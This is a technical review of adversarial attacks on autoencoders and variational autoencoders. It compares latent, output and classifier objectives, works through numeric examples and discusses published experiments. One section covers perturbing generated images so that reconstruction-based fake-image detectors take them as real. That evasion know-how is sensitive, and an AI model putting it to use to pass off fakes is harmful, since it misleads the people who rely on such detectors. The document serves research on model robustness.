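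In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) list transferability and imperceptibility alongside performance as criteria for attacks, and recommend measuring imperceptibility with image-quality scores such as structural similarity as well as with norms. Weak baselines still make results hard to interpret. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) correctly describes Carlini and Wagner's attacks as generally more powerful than FGSM and as a tougher benchmark for defences, but almost any iterative attack is more powerful than FGSM. When Mądry and colleagues ran a 40-step PGD attack on their robust MNIST classifier, its accuracy was 94.0% with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy, so the attack was slightly weaker with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

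AutoAttack cannot be applied to autoencoders without modification because its losses are computed from class scores. Auto-PGD works on autoencoders because it only requires a quantity to maximize, and its checkpoints, step-size halvings and restarts work just as well when that quantity is the distance between two latent codes.

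## Attack objectives: matching a code, a reconstruction or a class

Whichever loss the attacker chooses, an iterative attack computes a gradient, moves every pixel and clips the result. The loss determines what the attack achieves. About a year before the first attacks on autoencoders, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked image classifiers with a loss that contained no labels. They altered an image until its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, resembled those of a completely different image.

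### Matching hidden activations

The attacker starts from a source image $x$ and picks a guide image $x_g$. With $\phi_k(x)$ for the activations at layer $k$, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

If layer $k$ is the latent code of an autoencoder, this is a targeted latent attack with a fixed budget.

Sabour and colleagues worked mainly with Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier, and one of its last layers, FC7, which represents the 154,587 values of a colour image as 4,096 activations. They allowed each value to change by up to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. For 100 random pairs of source and guide, the classifier gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label.

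The attack brought the activations close to the guide's. At FC7, 12% of the original distance remained on average. Half the budget left 32%, and a budget of 25 left only 5%. Activations were harder to match at layers nearer the input. At the second convolutional layer, a budget of 10 left 66% of the distance.

A classifier has no decoder, so Sabour and colleagues used an inversion technique that reconstructs an image from a layer's activations. The images they recovered from the altered images' FC7 activations resembled the guides, although the altered images themselves still looked like the sources. An attacker who wants to control an autoencoder's reconstruction likewise needs an input that looks like one image but decodes to something resembling another.

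They also tested whether computing the gradient once would be enough, by replacing the network with a linear approximation. This approximation uses the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels) at the source image and never updates it. Minimising the same loss under the same limit then left at least 80% of the distance, whereas the full attack could reduce it to 50% or less at every layer from the second convolutional layer onwards. An attacker who wants a particular set of activations therefore has to recompute the gradient as the image changes.

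The attack did not depend on training. When Sabour and colleagues gave Caffenet random orthonormal weights, the attack at FC7 left 34% of the distance with a budget of 5 and 12% with a budget of 10, almost the same as in the trained network. They suggest that the vulnerability may be a property of the architecture.

The original feature-matching attack used L-BFGS-B, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the loss and keeps each variable within set limits. The software library CleverHans uses signed gradient steps instead. Its version starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and computes the squared distance between the two sets of activations. It uses the negative of this distance as the loss, so raising the loss brings the activations closer together. At each step, it moves every pixel by the step size and clips the result. The defaults are 10 steps of 0.05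 with a budget of 0.3. The library's PGD attack on labels runs the same loop with the classifier's loss, and its defaults are 40 steps of 0.01 with the same budget. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* distinguishes "label adversaries" from "feature adversaries", but the code for the two differs by only a few lines.

### A latent attack worked by hand

Take an encoder that turns three pixels into a code of two numbers, $z = Wx$, with

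$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input is $x_0 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Its code is $(0.5 + 0.25,\; -0.5 + 1) = (0.75, 0.5)$. The attacker wants the code $z_t = (0.9, 0.2)$ and minimises the squared distance to it:

$$J(x) = \|Wx - z_t\|_2^2, \qquad \nabla_x J = 2W^\top (Wx - z_t)$$

At the start the code misses the target by $(-0.15, 0.3)$, so the loss is $0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.1125$. The gradient is

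$$2\,(-0.15,\; -0.075 - 0.3,\; 0.6) = (-0.3, -0.75, 1.2)$$

The attack lowers the loss by moving each pixel against the sign of its gradient entry. With a step size of 0.05, the first two pixels rise to 0.55 and the third falls to 0.45. The gradient has the same signs at the second step.

| Steps taken | Input | Code | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.1125 | (−0.3, −0.75, 1.2) |
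| 1 | (0.55, 0.55, 0.45) | (0.825, 0.35) | 0.0281 | (−0.15, −0.375, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.2) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

After two steps the code matches the target exactly, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops. This required a budget of 0.1. With a budget of 0.05, the attack would have stopped after the first step, halfway to the target code. The step size also happens to land the code exactly on the target. With steps of 0.04, the loss would fall to 0.0045 after two steps, then the attack would overshoot the target on the third and alternate between those two points.

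The target code could have come from the image $(0.5, 0.8, 0.5)$, because $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$ and $-0.8 + 1 = 0.2$. Turning the original into that image would require changing the middle pixel by 0.3. The attack reached the same code without changing any pixel by more than 0.1, so any decoder would return the same reconstruction for the attacked image as for $(0.5, 0.8, 0.5)$. This is possible because the encoder discards information. Adding any multiple of $(-1, 2, 1)$ to an input leaves its code unchanged, so the attacker can choose, among the inputs with the target code, the one closest to the original.

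Suppose we add a decoder that ignores the second number in the code and sets all three pixels to the first. An output attack would compute its loss on the reconstruction, which depends only on the first number. The gradient at the start is $(-0.9, -0.45, 0)$, so the third pixel doesn't change. Two steps lead to $(0.6, 0.6, 0.5)$, whose code is $(0.9, 0.4)$. This code doesn't match the target's, but the reconstruction matches exactly. The latent attack changed the third pixel to correct the second number, which this decoder ignores. However, the output attack has to run the decoder and differentiate through it at every step.

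The attacker can also aim for a class. Suppose a classifier takes the code as input and assigns the target class whenever the first number exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The difference is 0.25 at the start and 0.475 after one signed step, so the label has flipped by the time the code is halfway to the target. Stopping there fools the classifier, but the decoder may well return something between the two images.

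### Distortion against success

Tabacof and colleagues cite the work on hidden activations as the closest to theirs. Their attack on autoencoders replaces the fixed budget with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \Delta(z', z_t) + C\|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } x + \delta \text{ stays in the valid range}$$

Here $z'$ is the code of the altered image and $z_t$ is the code of the target image. The distance $\Delta$ between codes was Euclidean for plain autoencoders, but for VAEs a KL divergence between the two encoder distributions worked better.

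When Tabacof and colleagues varied $C$ from about a millionth to about a million, similarity to the target rose almost linearly with distortion. Likewise, in the three-pixel encoder, half the perturbation moved the code exactly half the distance. This is true of any linear encoder, but for real encoders the nearly linear relationship is an empirical finding.

Distortions just large enough to mislead a classifier left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. For some pairs, Tabacof and colleagues found by hand a value of $C$ that kept the input distortion tolerable and gave a reasonable copy of the target. Adding distortion stopped helping much well before there was enough to replace the original with the target image, so the attack did better than painting the target over the original. MNIST models were much harder to attack than SVHN models, and VAEs were slightly harder to attack than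 plain autoencoders.

They concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers. Part of the difference, however, comes from the final step that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the wrong class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

where $u$ is the wrong class's raw score (or logit) minus the right class's. Suppose equal amounts of distortion raise $u$ from −6 to −3, 0, 3 and 6. The probability goes from 0.2% to 4.7%, 50%, 95.3% and 99.8%. The two middle portions of distortion account for nearly all of the change, although $u$ rose by the same amount each time, which is why the jump disappeared when Tabacof and colleagues plotted logits. A classifier attacker needs only enough distortion to bring $u$ past zero. An attacker who wants a clean copy of the target has to follow the line almost to its end.

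Tabacof and colleagues also tried a strict L-infinity limit like the one Sabour and colleagues used, but found it too restrictive because the reconstructions stayed visibly different from the target. Sabour and colleagues' attack on classifiers also sometimes failed on low-resolution images or hand-drawn characters, and for some of these they had to relax the limit until traces of the guide showed in the altered image.

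Image size is a possible explanation. When the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, the effect has to add up over many pixels, and an MNIST digit has 784 values, compared with 154,587 for a Caffenet input. Digits also differ from one another in only a few strokes. An L2 penalty lets the attacker concentrate most of the distortion on those strokes, but an L-infinity limit prevents this. Sabour and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including network depth and the class of natural images.

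### Three losses on one autoencoder

Kos and colleagues attacked the same VAE-GAN with three different losses, which makes their experiments the most direct early comparison of attack objectives. In each case they minimised

$$\lambda \|x' - x\|_2 + J_{\text{target}}(x')$$

with 1,000 iterations of Adam on MNIST. The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $C$. They used these losses for $J_{\text{target}}$:

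- **Classifier attack.** They froze the autoencoder, trained a classifier on its codes and used the classifier's loss for the target digit. The classifier had two hidden layers of 512 units and labelled 98.05% of the validation digits correctly.
- **Reconstruction-loss attack.** They took the reconstruction part of the VAE's training loss and replaced the original image in it with the reconstruction of the target. This is an output attack.
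- **Latent attack.** They used the L2 distance between the code of the altered image and a target code.

To judge the results, they encoded each reconstruction again and classified the new code. Classifying the altered image's own code would have been misleading, because an attack can change that code's label without changing the digit in the reconstruction.

The success rates in the table are averages over all 90 pairs of different source and target digits. On MNIST, the latent and reconstruction-loss attacks use class averages as targets.

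| | Classifier | Reconstruction loss | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: mean L2 distortion | 3.36 | 3.68 | 2.96 |
| MNIST: target digit reached | 22% | 76% | 78% |
| MNIST: seconds per 1,000 examples | 277 | 734 | 236 |
| SVHN: mean L2 distortion | 1.77 | 2.36 | 2.80 |
| SVHN: target digit reached | not reported | 3% | 51% |
| SVHN: seconds per 1,000 examples | 274 | 895 | 242 |

The reconstruction-loss attack took about three times as long as the latent attack on MNIST because it had to compute a full reconstruction at every iteration. The latent attack reached the target about as often on that dataset, with less distortion.

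The classifier attack fooled its classifier almost every time, but often failed to change the reconstruction as intended. With four as the target digit, the classifier labelled every altered code as a four, yet none of the reconstructions counted as a four, and most looked like fives. Kos and colleagues explain that the classifier sometimes gives confident labels to codes far from any it saw in training, and the decoder can't turn such codes into a plausible digit. They used the same classifier to create these attacks and to judge all three kinds of attack, which if anything should have favoured the classifier attack. On SVHN, they could not find a value of $\lambda$ that made the classifier attack effective.

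#### Choosing the target

A latent attack can target the code of a single image or the mean code of many images. Kos and colleagues introduced the mean version and point out that it lets the attacker design a target. An attacker who wants a thin, upright zero but has no such image can average the codes of thin zeros and upright zeros. Both versions seemed similarly effective to them.

A single image can be a bad target, though. In their MNIST results for single-image targets, no attack aimed at an eight produced a reconstruction that the classifier labelled as an eight. Attacks starting from a zero never changed the label, while attacks from every other digit always did. The simplest explanation is that the chosen eight's code decodes to something like a zero, and the attacks succeeded in matching that code. An attacker can avoid this by first reconstructing the target image and checking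 the result.

In these single-image results, Kos and colleagues report the same success rates for the latent and reconstruction-loss attacks, to the second decimal place, for all 90 pairs of digits. They say this is to be expected because both attacks had the same target image. But two different losses would rarely agree so precisely, so a copying error seems more likely. The averages of 78% and 76% come from separate results with class-average targets. Those results differ from pair to pair and support the same conclusion.

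#### One signed step against a thousand iterations

Kos and colleagues also tried FGSM, the single signed step, but the L2 optimisation gave much better results. When they used FGSM with the reconstruction loss in an untargeted attack on 100 digits, none of the plain VAE's reconstructions changed class, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did. They therefore concentrated on the optimisation method.

The two attacks in this comparison differ in both the number of gradient computations (one versus 1,000) and the norm (L-infinity versus L2). The results show that a single step is a poor attack on these autoencoders, as the linear test by Sabour and colleagues would suggest. They give little indication of how well iterative signed steps would have worked, because Kos and colleagues report no results for them.

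#### House numbers and faces

On SVHN, Kos and colleagues inspected 100 reconstructions from each of two attacks aimed at the same image of a zero. About 85 of the latent attack's reconstructions were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 for the reconstruction-loss attack. In a sample of 12 images altered by the latent attack, 11 reconstructed as zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either a zero or the original digit, so the sender of such an image might well notice the change.

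The ranking changed on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Kos and colleagues scaled these down to 64 by 64 pixels and used codes of 2,048 numbers. Faces have no natural classes, so they judged the reconstructions by eye. Most reconstructions from the latent attack reflected the target face very well, with a mean L2 distortion of 9.78. The reconstruction-loss attack gave even better results with a distortion of 8.98. (These figures are larger than those for digits mainly because the images have more pixels. Per value, the changes come to about 0.088 and 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than on MNIST.)

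### Why output attacks sometimes fail

Tabacof and colleagues attacked the latent code only after an attack on the output had failed. When they minimised the distance between the reconstruction and the target image, the reconstruction only became blurry. They do not say which distance or settings they used. Kos and colleagues say the output attack sounds similar to their own reconstruction-loss attack, which they found very successful.

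A later study by Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof, Valle and colleagues suggests that the problem lay in the set-up. They ran latent and output attacks on a standard VAE and measured the area under the distortion–distortion curve, where a lower value means a stronger attack. On MNIST, the area was 27% for latent attacks and 35% for output attacks. On SVHN, it was 19% for both. On CelebA, output attacks were stronger, with 27% against 31%. Output attacks can therefore work on VAEs, though they did somewhat worse than latent attacks on MNIST, where Kos and colleagues found almost no difference in success.

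A plausible explanation for the blurring is that blending the two digits removes most of the pixel error. Suppose a pixel is white in the current reconstruction and black in the target. Fading it to mid-grey reduces its squared error from 1 to 0.25. If the attack does this wherever the digits differ, it removes three quarters of the error and leaves a blurred mixture of both. To remove the rest, it has to move the code to a region where the decoder draws the other digit, and the gradient at the blurred image may not lead there. Blending pixels doesn't in itself reduce the loss of a latent attack, which depends only on the distance between codes.

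The choice of pixel loss could make this better or worse. A decoder for black-and-white digits normally computes a raw score for each pixel and converts it into a probability $p$ of white with the same S-shaped function that turned $u$ into a probability. If the target value is $t$, the derivatives of the pixel's loss with respect to the raw score are

$$\text{squared error: } 2(p - t)\,p(1-p), \qquad \text{cross-entropy: } p - t$$

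For a pixel that should be black, the squared error gives a derivative of about 0.02 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. The attack would mostly adjust pixels near $p = 0.5$, which tend to lie along the edges of strokes, and barely change the solid white ones. With cross-entropy the derivatives are 0.99 and 0.5, so the pixel with the larger error has more influence. Kos and colleagues used the cross-entropy from the VAE's training loss. If Tabacof and colleagues used squared error, this could account for much of the difference between them, but their paper does not state whether they did.

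Neither explanation accounts for the failure of Kos and colleagues' reconstruction-loss attack on SVHN. The classifier often assigned the attacked reconstructions to a wrong digit, but rarely to the intended one. Across target digits, it misclassified 29% to 34% of zeros, 8% to 19% of ones and 33% to 43% of eights. These rates depend mostly on the source digit, whereas a working targeted attack should produce rates that depend on the target, so the classifier probably misclassified a fixed share of reconstructions that the attack had hardly changed.

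The weight on distortion, $\lambda$, may partly explain why the reconstruction-loss attack did so poorly on SVHN. Kos and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 for both this attack and the latent attack, although the two losses measure different things and need not have similar scales. On CelebA, where the reconstruction-loss attack worked best, they tried several values between 0.1 and 0.75. The optimiser may also have got stuck on SVHN, since the reconstruction-loss perturbations were 84% as large as those of the latent attack but achieved almost nothing. Running the attack with a range of weights, as Tabacof and colleagues did for theirs, would have helped to separate these causes.

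The SVHN images are unlikely to be the cause, since Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found that their output attack did as well on them as their latent attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) describes attacks on encoders as an indirect way of attacking decoders. In these early experiments, the indirect attack took less computation and was more reliable, but a failed output attack is weak evidence that a model is robust until the attacker has tried other weights and distances.

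### Latent and pixel losses on large autoencoders

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) compares latent and pixel losses on much larger autoencoders, those of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. These autoencoders are also used to detect fake images. They tend to reconstruct generated images more accurately than real ones, so a low reconstruction error suggests a fake. The attacker perturbs a fake image to raise its error and make it pass as real.

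For both losses, Demchenko and colleagues started from a random point in the L-infinity box and took 20 signed steps, each a tenth of the budget. With $\delta$ for the perturbation, the attacker maximises one of

$$\|f_{\text{enc}}(x) - f_{\text{enc}}(x+\delta)\|_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x+\delta,\; f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x+\delta))\big)$$

LPIPS measures how different two images look, using their activations in a trained network, so an output attack that uses it is again matching or separating hidden activations. The pixel loss here compares the altered image with its own reconstruction, because that is the error the detector measures. The pixel loss in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* instead compares the attacked reconstruction with the clean one.

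Demchenko and colleagues scored three detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With budgets of 3 or 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, the score generally fell to 0.5 or below. The pixel loss was clearly more effective than the latent loss. For two of the detectors, the latent attack stopped improving beyond a certain budget. With the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder, the score of one of these two detectors levelled off at about 0.4 and then rose slightly.

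Replacing LPIPS with the mean squared error made the pixel attack considerably weaker, though it still worked in most configurations. The distance measure evidently matters a great deal, even when the attacker computes the loss at the same place in the network. The detectors in this experiment also use LPIPS to measure reconstruction error, so the LPIPS version of the attack maximised almost exactly the quantity that determined its success. The latent attack had no such advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that output attacks are generally stronger.

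The pixel loss also made the changes easier to see. On Midjourney-generated images, with a budget of 3 and the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder, both attacks brought the score to about 0.5. The LPIPS distance between the original and the altered image was about 0.24 for the latent loss and 0.38 for the pixel loss. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel but not how noticeable the overall pattern is, so attacks with the same budget and success rate can differ in how visible their changes are.

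Budgets this small make the L-infinity limit look far less restrictive than it did to Tabacof and colleagues. However, Demchenko and colleagues used images of 512 by 512 pixels, which have about a thousand times as many values as an MNIST digit. Their attack also only had to make the reconstruction worse, which is easier than steering it towards a chosen picture.

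## Attacking encoders with random or layered codes

A latent attack needs a measure of distance between codes. In a plain autoencoder, each code is a point, so straight-line distance works. A VAE's code is a distribution, so the attacker can change its means, its standard deviations or both, and doesn't know which sample the decoder will get.

### The KL divergence between two codes

Most latent attacks on VAEs compare the two distributions with the KL divergence, as Tabacof and colleagues did. For Gaussians with independent coordinates (diagonal Gaussians), it has an exact formula. Let $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ describe the code of the altered image and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ the code of the target:

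$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x')\,\|\,q(z|x_t)\big) = \sum_j \left[\log\frac{\sigma_{t,j}}{\sigma'_j} + \frac{\sigma_j'^2 + (\mu'_j - \mu_{t,j})^2}{2\sigma_{t,j}^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

If the target has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, this formula becomes the KL term of the VAE's training objective. The attacker can compute the formula and its gradient without sampling any codes.

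When the two standard deviations are equal, each coordinate's contribution to the divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by $2\sigma^2$. If the means differ by 0.3 in one coordinate and both standard deviations are 0.1, the divergence is $0.09/0.02 = 4.5$. The means are then three standard deviations apart, so the two images almost never receive the same code. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the divergence is $0.09/0.5 = 0.18$, which is 25 times smaller. The means are now only 0.6 standard deviations apart, and draws for one image could easily have come from the other.

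The weighting in the KL divergence affects which pixels the attack changes. The derivative with respect to a mean is $(\mu'_j - \mu_{t,j})/\sigma_{t,j}^2$. For a mean 0.3 above its target, this is 30 if the target's standard deviation is 0.1 and 1.2 if it is 0.5. Suppose that two coordinates with these standard deviations are both 0.3 above their targets, and that brightening a pixel moves one towards its target and the other away by the same amount. With the plain squared distance, the two effects cancel and the pixel's gradient is zero, but with the KL divergence, the coordinate with the smaller standard deviation determines whether the attack brightens or darkens the pixel.

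The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. If an untargeted attack reduces a coordinate's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 without moving the mean, the divergence from the clean code to the altered one is 10.4, but only 1.1 in the opposite order. An attacker who maximises the first can therefore raise the loss a great deal while the decoder still receives codes from the same region, so the reconstruction may hardly change.

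Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, used the symmetric KL divergence, which averages the two orders. This dampens the problem but doesn't remove it. In practice the choice may matter less than one would expect from the formula. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, compared four losses: the distance between means, the KL divergence in each order, and the symmetric version. They ran targeted and untargeted attacks on VAEs trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and found that no loss was consistently the best.

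### Attacking the mean and averaging over draws

The simplest way to deal with the randomness is to ignore it and compute the loss on the mean. This works when the standard deviations are small or when the system decodes the mean, as in the experiments by Kos and colleagues.

An output attack on a VAE that samples its codes has to deal with the draw. The attacker wants a perturbation that works for most draws, so the natural loss is an average over the noise $\eta$, and the usual estimate of its gradient uses $K$ draws at every step. With $\ell$ for the loss on the reconstruction:

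$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\text{dec}}(\mu(x') + \sigma(x') \odot \eta)\big)\Big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x'}\, \ell\big(f_{\text{dec}}(\mu(x') + \sigma(x') \odot \eta_k)\big)$$

This is a case of expectation over transformation, in which the attacker averages gradients over random changes to the input or the model.

Averaging gradients over draws matters more when the attack uses signed steps. Suppose the gradients for a pixel follow a Gaussian distribution across draws, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A single draw then gives the right sign only 58% of the time. The other 42% of the time, the attack moves the pixel a full step in the wrong direction, so its net progress is about 16% of what it would be if the sign were always right. Averaging 25 draws gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 100 gives it 98% of the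 time but takes 100 times as much computation as a single draw. Momentum takes less computation because it averages over successive steps instead.

In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues attacked a VAE that had a random correction step between its encoder and decoder. They reran the correction at every gradient update, and it could follow a different path each time, which made the perturbation harder to learn. Their loss uses one draw for each code, without averaging.

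Untargeted attacks have a further complication. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) describes a maximum-damage attack in which the attacker draws one code for the original image and another for the altered one. Two independent draws differ even if the image hasn't changed. For the codes themselves, the expected squared distance is

$$\|\mu' - \mu\|_2^2 + \sum_j \left(\sigma_j'^2 + \sigma_j^2\right)$$

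With 50 coordinates and standard deviations of 0.1, independent noise in the two codes adds 1 to the expected squared distance between them, while moving one mean by 0.3 adds only 0.09. Using the same noise for both codes removes the noise's contribution, but the gradient at the original image is then zero again, so the attack again needs a random start.

Noise during training affects how vulnerable the decoder is. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) argue in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that an almost noiseless autoencoder can behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes stand for completely different images. Noisy codes force the decoder to rebuild similar images from neighbouring codes. Camuto and colleagues tested the effect by training VAEs with a constant added to every standard deviation. VAEs trained with larger constants withstood larger perturbations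 and were more likely to reconstruct the original from an attacked image.

### Simple, convolutional and recurrent VAEs

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared latent and output attacks on a simple VAE with fully connected layers, a convolutional VAE, and DRAW. The latent attack minimised the KL divergence to the target's code, and the output attack minimised the L2 distance between the reconstruction and the target image. The convolutional VAE applies small filters across the image. DRAW is a recurrent VAE that builds up its reconstruction over several steps, and it can use an attention mechanism that limits each step to a small window of the image.

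They used 20 pairs of original and target images from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. For each pair, they ran the attack with 51 values of the weight $C$ and computed the area under the distortion–distortion curve. A larger area means a more resistant model. The table gives the averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Latent attacks | Output attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 25% | 27% |
| Convolutional VAE | 27% | 33% |
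| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19% | 27% |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33% | 37% |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75% | 26% |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95% | 47% |

The 16-step DRAW with attention looks almost invulnerable to latent attacks, but output attacks cut its score in half. Without attention, the 16-step version drops from 75% under latent attacks to 26% under output attacks. That is about the same as the simple VAE, so the extra steps gave it no protection against output attacks.

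In any case, a score of 95% suggests that the latent attack's optimisation failed, because simply fading the original image into the target would work far better. If the autoencoder reproduces each mixture faithfully, every tenth of the distortion closes a tenth of the gap to the target, so the curve is a straight diagonal and the area under it is 50%.

Sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, because the output attack involved random draws too. A more likely reason is that DRAW produces a new code at each of its 16 steps, and each code depends on the earlier draws. Many different sequences of codes may lead to the same picture. The output attack can use any of them, while the latent attack has to match the target's codes at each step.

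Attackers can pick whichever objective works better, so a model's resistance should be judged by its lower score. For the 16-step DRAW with attention, that is 47%, while Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report its average over both attacks, 71%. It still has the highest score of the six models, so their conclusion that it resists best holds, but by a smaller margin. The convolutional VAE's advantage over the simple VAE comes almost entirely from MNIST, where it scored 56% against output attacks and the simple VAE scored 35%.

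(Their text calls CelebA the hardest dataset to attack. That is true of the latent attacks, with an average of 49% compared with 47% for MNIST, but over both attacks MNIST has the higher score, 47% to 40%.)

Willetts and colleagues and *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* later cited this study, among others, when describing latent attacks as the most effective kind. The study's averages for the simple and convolutional VAEs support that description, but its results for the 16-step DRAW contradict it. A defence tested only against latent attacks could look as strong as DRAW did.

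### Damage to the code and damage to the image

In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues measured the damage to the code with the symmetric KL divergence between the clean and attacked codes. For images, they used multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), which compares the structure of two images at several resolutions and equals 1 when they are identical. They used it to compare the altered input with the original, and the attacked reconstruction with the clean one. In targeted attacks, they also compared the attacked reconstruction with that of the target.

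Their targeted attack minimised the symmetric KL divergence to the target's code. The untargeted attack moved the mean of the code as far as possible, using a linear approximation:

$$\|\mu(x+\delta) - \mu(x)\|_2^2 \approx \|J\delta\|_2^2$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the mean with respect to the pixels, at the original image. The attacker computes $J$ only once per image, which saves time. The approximation can't distinguish a perturbation from its negative, however, because $J\delta$ and $-J\delta$ have the same length. Different starting points also led to different perturbations, so the researchers ran the attack six times for each image. Sabour and colleagues' test on classifiers, in which a fixed Jacobian left most of the distance to the target, suggests that recomputing it would make the attack stronger.

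Both attacks limited the perturbation's norm to at most 1. If this was the L2 norm, the average change per pixel on a 28 by 28 image was at most about 0.036.

Kuzina and colleagues ran both attacks on Fashion-MNIST against a series of $\beta$-VAEs. A $\beta$-VAE multiplies the KL term in the VAE training objective by a factor $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the codes closer to the prior. As $\beta$ rose, the attacks moved the codes less, so the models became more robust by this measure, but the images showed no such improvement. Under the targeted attack, the reconstructions of the altered inputs remained closer to the target's reconstruction than to the original's, while the altered inputs still looked like the originals.

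The two measures can disagree because $\beta$ changes the scale of the code space. The average divergence between an image's code and the prior fell from 15.1 at $\beta = 1$ to 3.9 at $\beta = 10$, so the codes lie closer together relative to their noise, and a smaller move is enough to get from one image to another. In the example with a shift of 0.3, the divergence likewise depended on the standard deviation even though the means moved by the same amount. A KL divergence between codes is useful as an attack loss on one model but is a poor way to compare models.

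Follow-up results were mixed, so a larger $\beta$ is at best an unreliable defence. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues maximised the symmetric KL divergence with 50 steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, from ten random starts per image. They tested $\beta$ values of 2, 5 and 10 and reported the most robust. Compared with an ordinary VAE, the $\beta$-VAE raised the similarity between the clean and attacked reconstructions from 0.70 to 0.75 on MNIST and from 0.36 to 0.50 on a coloured version of MNIST, but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.52 on Fashion-MNIST. (The 0.50 is from their appendix. Their main results give 0.75, which is probably a copying error because it matches the plain MNIST figure.)

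### Which layer of a hierarchical code to attack

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes, from $z_1$, the closest to the image, up to $z_L$. In NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE that generates high-quality images, the encoder computes the top code from the image first. It then computes each lower code from the image together with the codes above it:

$$q(z_1, \dots, z_L|x) = q(z_L|x) \prod_{l=1}^{L-1} q(z_l\,|\,z_{l+1}, \dots, z_L, x)$$

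The KL divergence between two layered codes splits into one term per layer. Given the codes in the layers above, each term can be computed exactly with the Gaussian formula. But those codes are random, so the attacker has to sample them, and averaging over several samples becomes useful even in a latent attack.

The attacker also has to choose which layers to include in the loss, and the right choice depends on how the layers connect to the decoder. Willetts and colleagues studied VAEs in which the layers form a chain and the decoder receives only the bottom code, $z_1$. A regularisation method that had made VAEs with one layer more robust did not do the same for these models. They suggest that the chain is the cause, because an attacker who controls $z_1$ controls the reconstruction, whatever happens in the layers above.

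For NVAE, Kuzina and colleagues instead recommended attacking the top few layers, and included only those in the loss. They assumed that the top codes carry the large features of an image and the lower ones its details. Changing the top codes in NVAE also affects the codes below, because the encoder uses the upper codes to compute the lower ones. They ran 45 attacks on a model trained on CelebA, using three targets for each of 15 original faces. The first three rows of results give MS-SSIM, and the last gives the symmetric KL divergence between the clean and the attacked code.

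| Top layers in the loss | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input and original | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Attacked and clean reconstruction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Attacked and target's reconstruction | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Movement of the code | 270 | 281 | 328 | 803 |

The attack worked best on two layers. The altered faces were almost indistinguishable from the originals by MS-SSIM, but their reconstructions took on the target's head position, hairstyle and smile. With eight layers, the reconstruction was slightly closer to the original's reconstruction than to the target's. Yet the code moved about three times as far as with one or two layers, so distance in code space was again a poor predictor of damage to the image. Part of the increase may come from adding up more layers, if the measure covers only the attacked layers.

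One possible reason for the decline is that the lower layers describe fine detail with many numbers and little noise. Their terms would then dominate the KL loss, and the attack would use the allowed perturbation to match skin texture instead of the shape of the head. But these results come from only 45 attacks on one model, and two layers may not be the best choice for another hierarchical VAE.

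Researchers detect unusual images with a modified version of the VAE objective that replaces some of the lower codes with draws from the prior. Kuzina and colleagues found that the attacked faces scored as more anomalous than the real ones, however many codes they replaced. They had not designed the attack to avoid detection, so an attack that included this score in its loss might be harder to detect.

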